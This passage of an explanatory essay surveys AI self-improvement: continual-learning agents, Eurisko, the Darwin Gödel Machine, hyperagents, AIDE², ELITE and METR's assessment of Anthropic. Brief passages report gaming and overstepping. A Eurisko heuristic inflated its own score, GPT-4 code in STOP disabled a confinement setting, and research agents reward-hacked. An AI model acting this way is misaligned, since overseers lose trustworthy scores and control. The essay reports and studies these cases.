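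Those figures sound worse than they are, because an agent that fails one assignment forfeits the rest of the ladder. An agent with a constant 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46 per cent of all assignments and finish about 24 per cent of the ladders, which almost exactly matches the observed result. So the best agent may have passed three-quarters of the assignments it reached, and it could have done so without learning anything from one assignment to the next. But if the later assignments are harder, an agent could be learning and still have a steady pass rate. Comparing each agent with a copy that starts fresh would help to settle this.

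Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025, Patel predicted gradual progress. He expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and thought it would count as real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how researchers once used the term only for training a network's weights on a series of tasks, and now also apply it to what an agent keeps in its files. By the wider definition many agents already learn continually, though few learn as much from a month at work as the clerk does.

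In the same essay, which a forum reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also noted that the laboratories pay for practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job. That goes a little too far, because companies also train people before they start work, and a skill trained into the shared weights reaches every customer at once.

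### Do agents improve only when somebody tells them to?

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers decided that the agent should learn, and either instructed it to take notes or built the program that saved the records. *Continual Learning Exam* sorts agents into five tiers by how much they decide for themselves. In the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and when. In the second, the agent makes those decisions while working on goals that others set, and in the highest, it chooses its own research problems. Current products such as Codex belong to the lowest tier but show some signs of the second, because the agent can choose what to write in the memory its developers gave it.

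A direct test would give two identical agents the same month of work and an empty folder, and tell only one of them to keep notes. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) comes close to this, but it tests how agents use advice, not how they write it. In one setting, the agent was told to load the skills people had written for its task. In another, it had the same skills but could decide whether to load them, and in a third it also had to pick them out from irrelevant ones. Performance dropped substantially across the three settings. However, agents in Li and colleagues' study usually opened the skills that people had written, even though they were never told which ones to use.

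Like the architect who never wrote her script, an agent asked to enter invoices has little reason to write notes for later work. Stroganov's models rewrote their own prompts without a set goal, but he had given them little else to do.

Some improvement happens without such instruction. Nobody told the agents in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment to work faster, but they did once they had their old records, much as the clerk speeds up with practice. Unlike the clerk, the agents needed someone to build their memory for them.

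People seldom keep a log of their mistakes just because they know they should, so a manager who wants clerks to do it has to remind them repeatedly. A developer can write the instruction into an agent's scaffolding once, and every copy of the agent will receive it each time it runs. Agents may therefore depend on instructions more than people do, but this dependence may hold them back less, provided that someone thinks to give the instruction and checks that the notes are useful.

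## Programs that rewrite their own code

A notes file changes the information available to an agent, but an agent that can write software can also edit the program that reads and writes the notes. The fair human comparison is a competent programmer working on her own tools, because the part of the agent that corresponds to her brain stays fixed in nearly all the systems described below.

### A compiler that compiles itself

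The simplest case is an optimizing compiler, which Chiang and Yudkowsky both mention. It can compile its own source code, but doing so makes it faster only once.

Suppose a programmer writes an optimizing compiler and compiles it with an old one that doesn't optimize. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old one compiled it, and might take ten minutes on a large job. If she then has it compile its own source code, the new copy might do the same job in four minutes. If she compiles the source code again with this faster copy, she gets an identical copy.

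To see why, let $s$ be the source code of the optimizing compiler and $c(s)$ the machine code that a compiler $c$ makes from it. If $c_0$ is the plain compiler, then

$$c_1 = c_0(s), \qquad c_2 = c_1(s), \qquad c_3 = c_2(s)$$

$c_1$ and $c_2$ run at different speeds, but both follow the translation rules written in $s$, so they turn the same input into the same output. Therefore $c_3 = c_2$, and every later copy is identical too. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, use this to catch errors. They build the compiler three times and check that the last two copies match.

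The program can improve further only if someone or something writes better rules into $s$. Self-modifying programs differ mainly in where they get such changes and how they decide which ones to keep.

### AM and Eurisko

In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematics. It started with about a hundred basic concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One kind of heuristic was to generalize any concept that had very few examples. AM applied whichever heuristic looked most promising, scored each new concept for interest and built on those that scored highest. It arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, and at the old conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

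AM then slowed down. It could invent concepts but not heuristics, and Lenat thought it slowed down because it had moved from sets to numbers while its heuristics were still mostly about sets.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, stored heuristics in the same form as concepts, so a heuristic could edit another heuristic or itself. Each heuristic had a worth score, which rose when the heuristic led to something useful. Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets for a national tournament in the space-battle game *Traveller*, and won in 1981 and 1982. He went through the program's results and threw out bad ideas, and he estimated his own share of the first win at about 60 per cent.

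One of Eurisko's heuristics reached a very high score by adding its own name to the list of contributors whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat had to prevent the program from modifying part of its code.

The deeper problem was finding good changes. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that AM had worked because it made small edits to short programs in the language Lisp, which suits mathematics so well that a small edit often produces more meaningful mathematics. Heuristics are longer and messier, and a small edit to one usually produces nonsense. Lenat came to think that such programs needed far more knowledge of the world, and he spent the following decades writing it down by hand for a project called Cyc.

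### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in 2003, could never adopt a bad change as Eurisko did, provided that its assumptions were true. In this design on paper, one part of the program works on the task. Another part goes through possible proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, its surroundings and its goal. The program may rewrite anything in itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it proves that

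$$E[u \mid \text{rewrite now}] > E[u \mid \text{keep searching}]$$

where $E[u]$ is how well the program can expect to do by its goal. The right-hand side covers everything that further search might turn up, so the machine would not accept a small gain now if waiting promised a larger one.

But hardly any useful change comes with such a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. The tool will probably help, but one that suits some projects may confuse the agent in others. Its effect also depends on how developers trained the model, so nobody can derive it from axioms. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a practical version of Schmidhuber's idea only became possible with capable language-model agents, and the recent systems run experiments instead of requiring a proof.

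### STOP and the strength of the model

A language model also solves Lenat's problem, at least in part, because its edits to a program usually make sense. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and three colleagues relied on this in the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. They began with a short program called the improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by the average quality of the programs it produced on a set of sample tasks.

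With GPT-4 as the model, the average rose over a few rounds. The new improvers used methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good solutions, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. These are textbook methods, so they were presumably in GPT-4's training data. With the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average fell, even though the loop was the same. Whether a program improves or damages itself can therefore depend on the model that generates the edits.

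Because GPT-4 itself never changed, Zelikman and his colleagues did not call STOP full recursive self-improvement. They also found that the code GPT-4 wrote occasionally switched off a setting meant to confine it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own Python code and keeps every version that still works. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a simple agent, a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with one tool for running commands and another that could only view or overwrite whole files. They ran 80 rounds of self-editing, each producing one new agent, and tested the agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. In separate runs, they used Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

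They chose coding because editing one's own code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at making the next edit. In the notation of the first section, improving $\Pi$ also improves $f$.

To choose which agent will edit itself next, the program gives each one a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks that agent $i$ solves and $n_i$ is the number of working agents it has produced. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents that solve more tasks are more likely to be selected, but an agent's weight falls as it produces more working agents.

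### One generation, step by step

Suppose that the original agent, A, has produced B and C, and that B has produced D. (The scores in this example are invented.)

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2 | 0.016 | 3% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 30% |
| C | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 26% |
| D | 35% | 0 | 0.182 | 40% |

B is the best agent, but D is more likely to be picked because it has no children yet. Suppose C is picked.

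OpenAI's model o1 now reads C's code, the log of a task that C failed, and the hidden tests for that task. C had to change one line in a 900-line file, but its tool could only overwrite entire files, so it wrote out the whole file again and accidentally left out a function. The o1 model writes an ordinary feature request for a command that replaces only one passage. C adds the command to its own code, which produces a new agent, E. The real runs included a change of this kind.

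E first tries 10 tasks and solves 5, so it can evidently still edit code. It then tries 50 more and solves 21, which brings its score to 26 out of 60, or 43 per cent. Because that is above 40 per cent and among the two best scores so far, E tries another 140 tasks and solves 56, for a final score of 82 out of 200, or 41 per cent. The longer test is worth the money because luck alone can easily move a score on 60 tasks by six points.

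E joins the archive. C stays too, but its weight halves because it now has one working child. If the edit had broken E's ability to change files, the program would have discarded E. That happened to about half the new agents in the real SWE-bench run.

### How much of the gain came from self-improvement?

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The same agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the loop had used to choose between agents, so selecting it by its score on those tasks seems to have inflated that score by several points. The SWE-bench figure is probably somewhat inflated for the same reason.

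Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with a part missing:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, the original simple agent made all the changes, and the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11. So about a third of the gain depended on self-improvement in the strict sense, though this estimate rests on single runs. The full system cost about $22,000 to run, compared with about $10,000 for the version without self-improvement.

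The archive mattered even more, because without it one bad edit spoiled every version that came after. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their parents, and a program that kept only improvements would have dropped them.

Some of the loop's improvements also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0 per cent. The Polyglot agent, which the loop had developed using o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. I suspect that much of the Polyglot gain came from working around o3-mini's weaknesses.

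The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors. One of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores an agent by how well its descendants perform, on the theory that a mediocre agent may still be a good starting point.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses o1 in a fixed step that decides what to improve. People wrote this step for coding, and it is not much use for other tasks. The argument for choosing coding also doesn't apply to other tasks, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't get better at editing Python.

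*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moved this step into the editable code. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that makes changes and can also rewrite itself. The second part's first instruction is a single sentence telling it to modify any part of the code. The hyperagent cannot change the model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds, and in the main experiments it also cannot change the rule for choosing parents.

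On Polyglot, the hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also improved at designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot and at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, where their score rose from 0 to 71 per cent. The first agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. A human-written reviewing program scored 63 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59 per cent on the papers after the researchers rewrote its fixed step by hand for these tasks, and the gap between its score and the hyperagents' could be due to chance.

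One experiment tested whether the improving part had improved. The researchers took hyperagents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improving part, let it make 50 new versions of the part that did the grading, and measured how much the best version improved on the original.

| Carried over from the earlier run | Median gain on the new job |
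|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The part that does the task | 10 points |
| The part that makes changes | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is close to the fair comparison that *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* calls for, and it is good evidence that $f$ got better. It improved partly because hyperagents had written themselves a program for tracking scores and a memory for what they had learned. One entry in the memory records that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that a later correction went so far that version 66 accepted 94 per cent of papers. The memory reads much like the clerk's log of mistakes. Nobody had asked the agent to keep one, although the instruction to modify the code gave it a reason to.

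The improved procedure seems to have helped more at the start than in the long run. In the grading job, too, the agents began at 0 because of the format of their answers, so some of the 62 points came from fixing that. When the researchers let the part that makes improvements keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience ended at 64 per cent and those without it at 61, which is not a reliable difference. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish improvement that speeds itself up.

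### AIDE² and tasks outside the loop

A program that uses a score to choose changes to its own code may end up raising the score without getting better at the task. AIDE², which the company Weco AI described in September 2026, guards against this by using two sets of scores. It edits an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target or improving another agent's prompts. The agent sees one set of scores while it works, and AIDE² uses the other set, which the agent never sees, to decide whether to keep a rewrite. Every version has the same budget.

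In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues ran AIDE² for eight days. It proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the visible scores, so without the hidden scores AIDE² would have accepted many changes that didn't really help. Two other full runs kept two and four rewrites.

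The researchers then tested the result on four benchmarks they had not used in the run and compared it with the agent that Weco's own engineers had developed over two years.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (performance rating) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine learning competitions (percentile) | 67.8 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Research code (average improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
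| Weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

This is the strongest evidence so far that such gains carry over to new tasks, although it comes from the company that makes the product. The striking weather result comes from only three attempts at one task. The final agent found the same kind of solution every time, while each of the other two agents found a comparable one at most once.

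The changes are sensible engineering. The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far and read its entire history before each step. The final agent switches between five styles of solution and reads a short summary of its history, which makes its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Some changes do nothing. One was a rule against choosing a solution that scored high by luck, but when the researchers replayed it over the test runs, it had never changed a choice.

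The researchers also measured reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and a case counted as reward hacking if a program looked faster when tested alone but crashed, or lost more than half of its speedup, in a real training run. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 32 per cent for the final one, compared with 39 per cent for the engineers' agent. These rates represent roughly 21, 12 and 15 of only 38 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the difference between 12 and 15 could easily be luck.

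The loop didn't reward this honesty directly, but the hidden scores may have rewarded it indirectly, because a trick that works only on the visible score doesn't help a rewrite survive. During the run, the agent even fixed a faulty scoring script that failed every test case whenever one crashed.

AIDE² is in one respect less recursive than its description suggests. The engineers' agent, running on the more powerful Claude Opus 4.7, did all the rewriting, while the agent it was editing ran on Gemini 3 Flash. So Srikanth and colleagues tried an "ignition test", in which they gave the rewriting job to the version that was best after 50 steps and compared it with the engineers' agent. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40. If improvements were compounding, they should have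 appeared in this test, but three runs are too few to show that the faster progress was more than luck.

### Choosing changes without task scores

All this testing is expensive. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues asked whether an agent could do without it. In their system, ELITE, the agent reads its own code and lists seven weaknesses. It writes seven new versions of itself, each fixing one weakness. Then it reads all seven, decides which fixes fit together, and builds those into a single successor. A fixed set of checks makes sure that the successor runs and can call its tools, but no version attempts a benchmark task until the process is over.

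The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines, using the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
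| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

The first column favours the two older systems, because they used scores on those same 60 tasks to choose their changes. ELITE is still behind by less than two tasks. Its scores rose on the other two benchmarks while theirs barely changed, which suggests that much of what the older systems had learned was specific to the 60 tasks. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind on the first benchmark but again did best on the others. In a single run, a version of ELITE that picked one of the seven by its scores on 30 of the 60 tasks showed the same pattern, reaching 91.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0 per cent on Polyglot.

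An agent can improve without testing whether it has improved. A good programmer can often tell by reading a colleague's code that it is better than the old version, and a language model has been trained on a great deal of code. ELITE therefore replaces the test with the model's judgement, which is sometimes wrong. In the one run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score. Without the fixed checks, the average over the three benchmarks ended at 52.0 per cent, below the starting agent's 62.7.

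Most of the gain in that run also came at once. The first accepted update raised the score from 60.0 to 81.7 per cent, and later updates together added 5 points. The compiler improves less, but follows a similar pattern. One explanation is that the agent soon used up the good ideas a fixed model could produce for building a coding agent. Another is that a score above 80 per cent leaves less to gain.

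### The systems compared

| System | Can change | Stays fixed | Gain | Time or cost | Where it levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-compiling compiler | Its machine code | Its source code | Faster compiling | One extra compilation | After one pass |
| AM | Its concepts | Its heuristics | From sets to prime numbers | Small by present standards | When it left set theory |
| Eurisko | Concepts and heuristics | A protected core | Two tournament wins, with Lenat's help | Many nights of computing | When edits to heuristics stopped being useful |
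| Gödel machine | Everything in its software, after a proof | Its axioms, until it proves a change useful | None measured | No full version exists | Would stop when it found no proof |
| STOP | The improver | Model, tasks and scoring | Rose with GPT-4, fell with weaker models | A few rounds | Not tested for long |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model, diagnosis step, archive rules and tests | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench | About $22,000 and two weeks | Unclear after 80 rounds |
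| Hyperagents | The agent and its improver | Model, tests and, mostly, choice of parents | 0 to 71% on paper review | About 84 million tokens for 100 rounds | Earlier experience barely raised the final score |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Both models, the editing agent and the hidden tests | Better on four outside benchmarks | Eight days | Last accepted rewrite at step 85 of 99 |
| ELITE | The agent's code | Model and validity checks | 60.0% to 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro | About $8 and five hours | Mostly after the first accepted update |

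The costs are hard to compare because model prices have fallen. Running the Darwin Gödel Machine cost $22,000 in its own paper and $45 in Ren's experiment, which used a much cheaper model and fewer tests.

Unlike SEAL, all five of the systems that use language models changed the scaffolding around a model and left its weights alone. In every case, people set the goal, supplied the test or checks, started the loop and paid for it. These agents are like programmers who rewrite their own scripts, checklists and working habits because an employer has told them to, though they do it far more thoroughly than most programmers would. This counts against the view that a general intelligence will leave its methods alone, but only for an intelligence that somebody has put in such a loop.

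Better scaffolding helps more on some tasks than on others. Srikanth and colleagues tried their starting and final agents with several models, on a budget of $20 a run. In programming contests, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final scaffolding, ahead of the much stronger Claude Fable 5, which scored 1,796 with the starting scaffolding. In machine learning competitions, Fable 5 did about equally well with either scaffolding. A strong model apparently needs less help from its scaffolding on some kinds of work. On such work, an agent has little left to gain from rewriting its scaffolding unless it can also help to train a better model.

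## AI that helps to build its successors

AI companies already have their models do part of the work of training better ones. The models write training code, run experiments and find the cause when a training run crashes, while people decide what to build. The fair human comparison for this process is a whole research laboratory.

### What the companies report

Most of the figures on this work come from the companies themselves. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this second figure almost certainly overstates the gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Tom's Hardware adds that nobody has audited the figures, which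 Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code that trains Anthropic's large models, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train those models 52 times as fast.

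The models can also design experiments when somebody else has set the goal. In one project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale where 0 was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100 was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 in a week, and the agents reached 97. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times as long as two people work in a week, but their computing cost only $22.50 an hour, or $18,000 in total. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

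Testing whether a model can choose what to do next is harder. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. For Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier, the figure was 51 per cent. The models are evidently improving, but the researcher had made a mistake in every case, so the figures don't show that a model usually chooses better than a researcher.

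In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, but the company used its own models to make the ratings. In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that a person still had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

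### Faster work and faster research

A company can write eight times as much code without doing eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried to estimate how much the rise in code had increased research output. For example, if research depends equally on code and on everything else, with output proportional to the square root of each, then eight times the code gives $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times the research. Kwa concluded that researchers' output had at least doubled under every model of research he tried. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much now as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

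Researchers' own estimates don't settle how much AI speeds up their work. In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would do just as well without AI if all its technical staff worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls this very unlikely.

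People also use AI to save time on work that wasn't worth much time. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. An example from Anthropic may show why. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Claude didn't save the company four years if nobody would have spent that long on those errors.

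### Research without a fixed goal

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

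Two papers are a small sample, and the judges may have preferred their own approach to their own question. But the outcome fits Anthropic's description of its models as matching skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but being much weaker at choosing goals.

Anthropic replies that this weakness may not matter much. New ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the architecture behind all current leading models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the sort of work Claude does well. If setting directions takes 10 per cent of a researcher's time and AI does the other 90 per cent instantly, she could set ten times as many directions. In practice the gain would be smaller, because she also has to check the AI's work and the experiments have to wait for chips.

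### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, quoted by the newsletter thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the material METR saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, surveys, and about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR worked from records and interviews and never tried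 the unreleased models itself.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, so if the index had been rising by 10 points a year, it would now rise by about 19. "Twice as fast" refers to this rate, and doesn't mean that the models are twice as good.

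| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty varies. According to Brinsa, METR said that most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to what the public evidence can support. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or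 Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

The system card (a technical report that comes with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Public releases alone would have shown less of a change.

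METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If that guess is right, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

Any guess about how much of the speedup came from AI is hard to check, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup.

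METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic's models mostly speed up research by assisting staff, although researchers spoke of "signs of life" in more independent work. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress within the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that assessment, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

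The main estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks that a program can check, or because Anthropic had progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. It could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index misses part of the models' practical effect. Most of the team supported the estimate, but some disagreed.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. METR also discloses that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divides its computing between safety and capabilities. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

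Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could become a roadmap for other companies to go faster. This worry is reasonable if the details explain the speedup. But it also means that the public is likely to see less of the evidence for self-improvement as that evidence gets stronger.

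### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic's estimates moved towards METR's over the year. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of the company's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff.

Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). According to Brinsa, the company was less definite in the private version of the report, where its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2 and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had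 already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, but Anthropic still did not find a sustained doubling. Then, a few days before METR published, the company told investors in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

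*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out that definition. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. The cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

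She may be right, but METR's figure doesn't quite establish it. METR compared the present pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's definition uses the *fastest* sustained past rate. If Anthropic had an earlier, faster stretch, the present pace would be less than double that rate. McCandlish said in November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the definition.

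### Whose self is improved?

When Claude writes code for training the next Claude, its own weights don't change. The successor benefits, and the older model usually goes out of use. This still counts as self-improvement under the definition used from the start, but what improves over time is the laboratory, with its staff, models, chips and code.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, calls this weak recursion, in which a technology helps to produce more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the rails for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor alone. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened. Ball adds that even people don't do it, because each generation leaves more knowledge to the next but doesn't design better brains for its children.

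The remark about children is true, but like Chiang's IQ argument, it is weak evidence about machines. A model that could do all the work of an AI company's staff could design its successors in a way that parents cannot design their children.

Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion. One of his reasons is that METR measured improvement on "well-specified tasks", and he asks who specifies them. He reads too much into the phrase, which describes the benchmark tasks, not the research that produced the models. His conclusion is still sound, because METR found separately that AI mostly assists people and can't yet make the most important contributions alone.

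He also points out that Anthropic needs chips to run its agents, not only to train models. Every leading company has enormously increased its spending on chips for running agents since METR's baseline period. So even if AI caused most of the acceleration, Anthropic also had to pay for much more AI.

Cotra thinks the help models give in building their successors is much larger than a doubling suggests and could soon grow very quickly, though she doesn't claim that they already design their successors alone. Ball accepts that weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year than it ever has. They disagree mainly about how alarming this is. The distinction between weak and strong recursion doesn't settle that, because people could remain in charge of a process that still went very fast.

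### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

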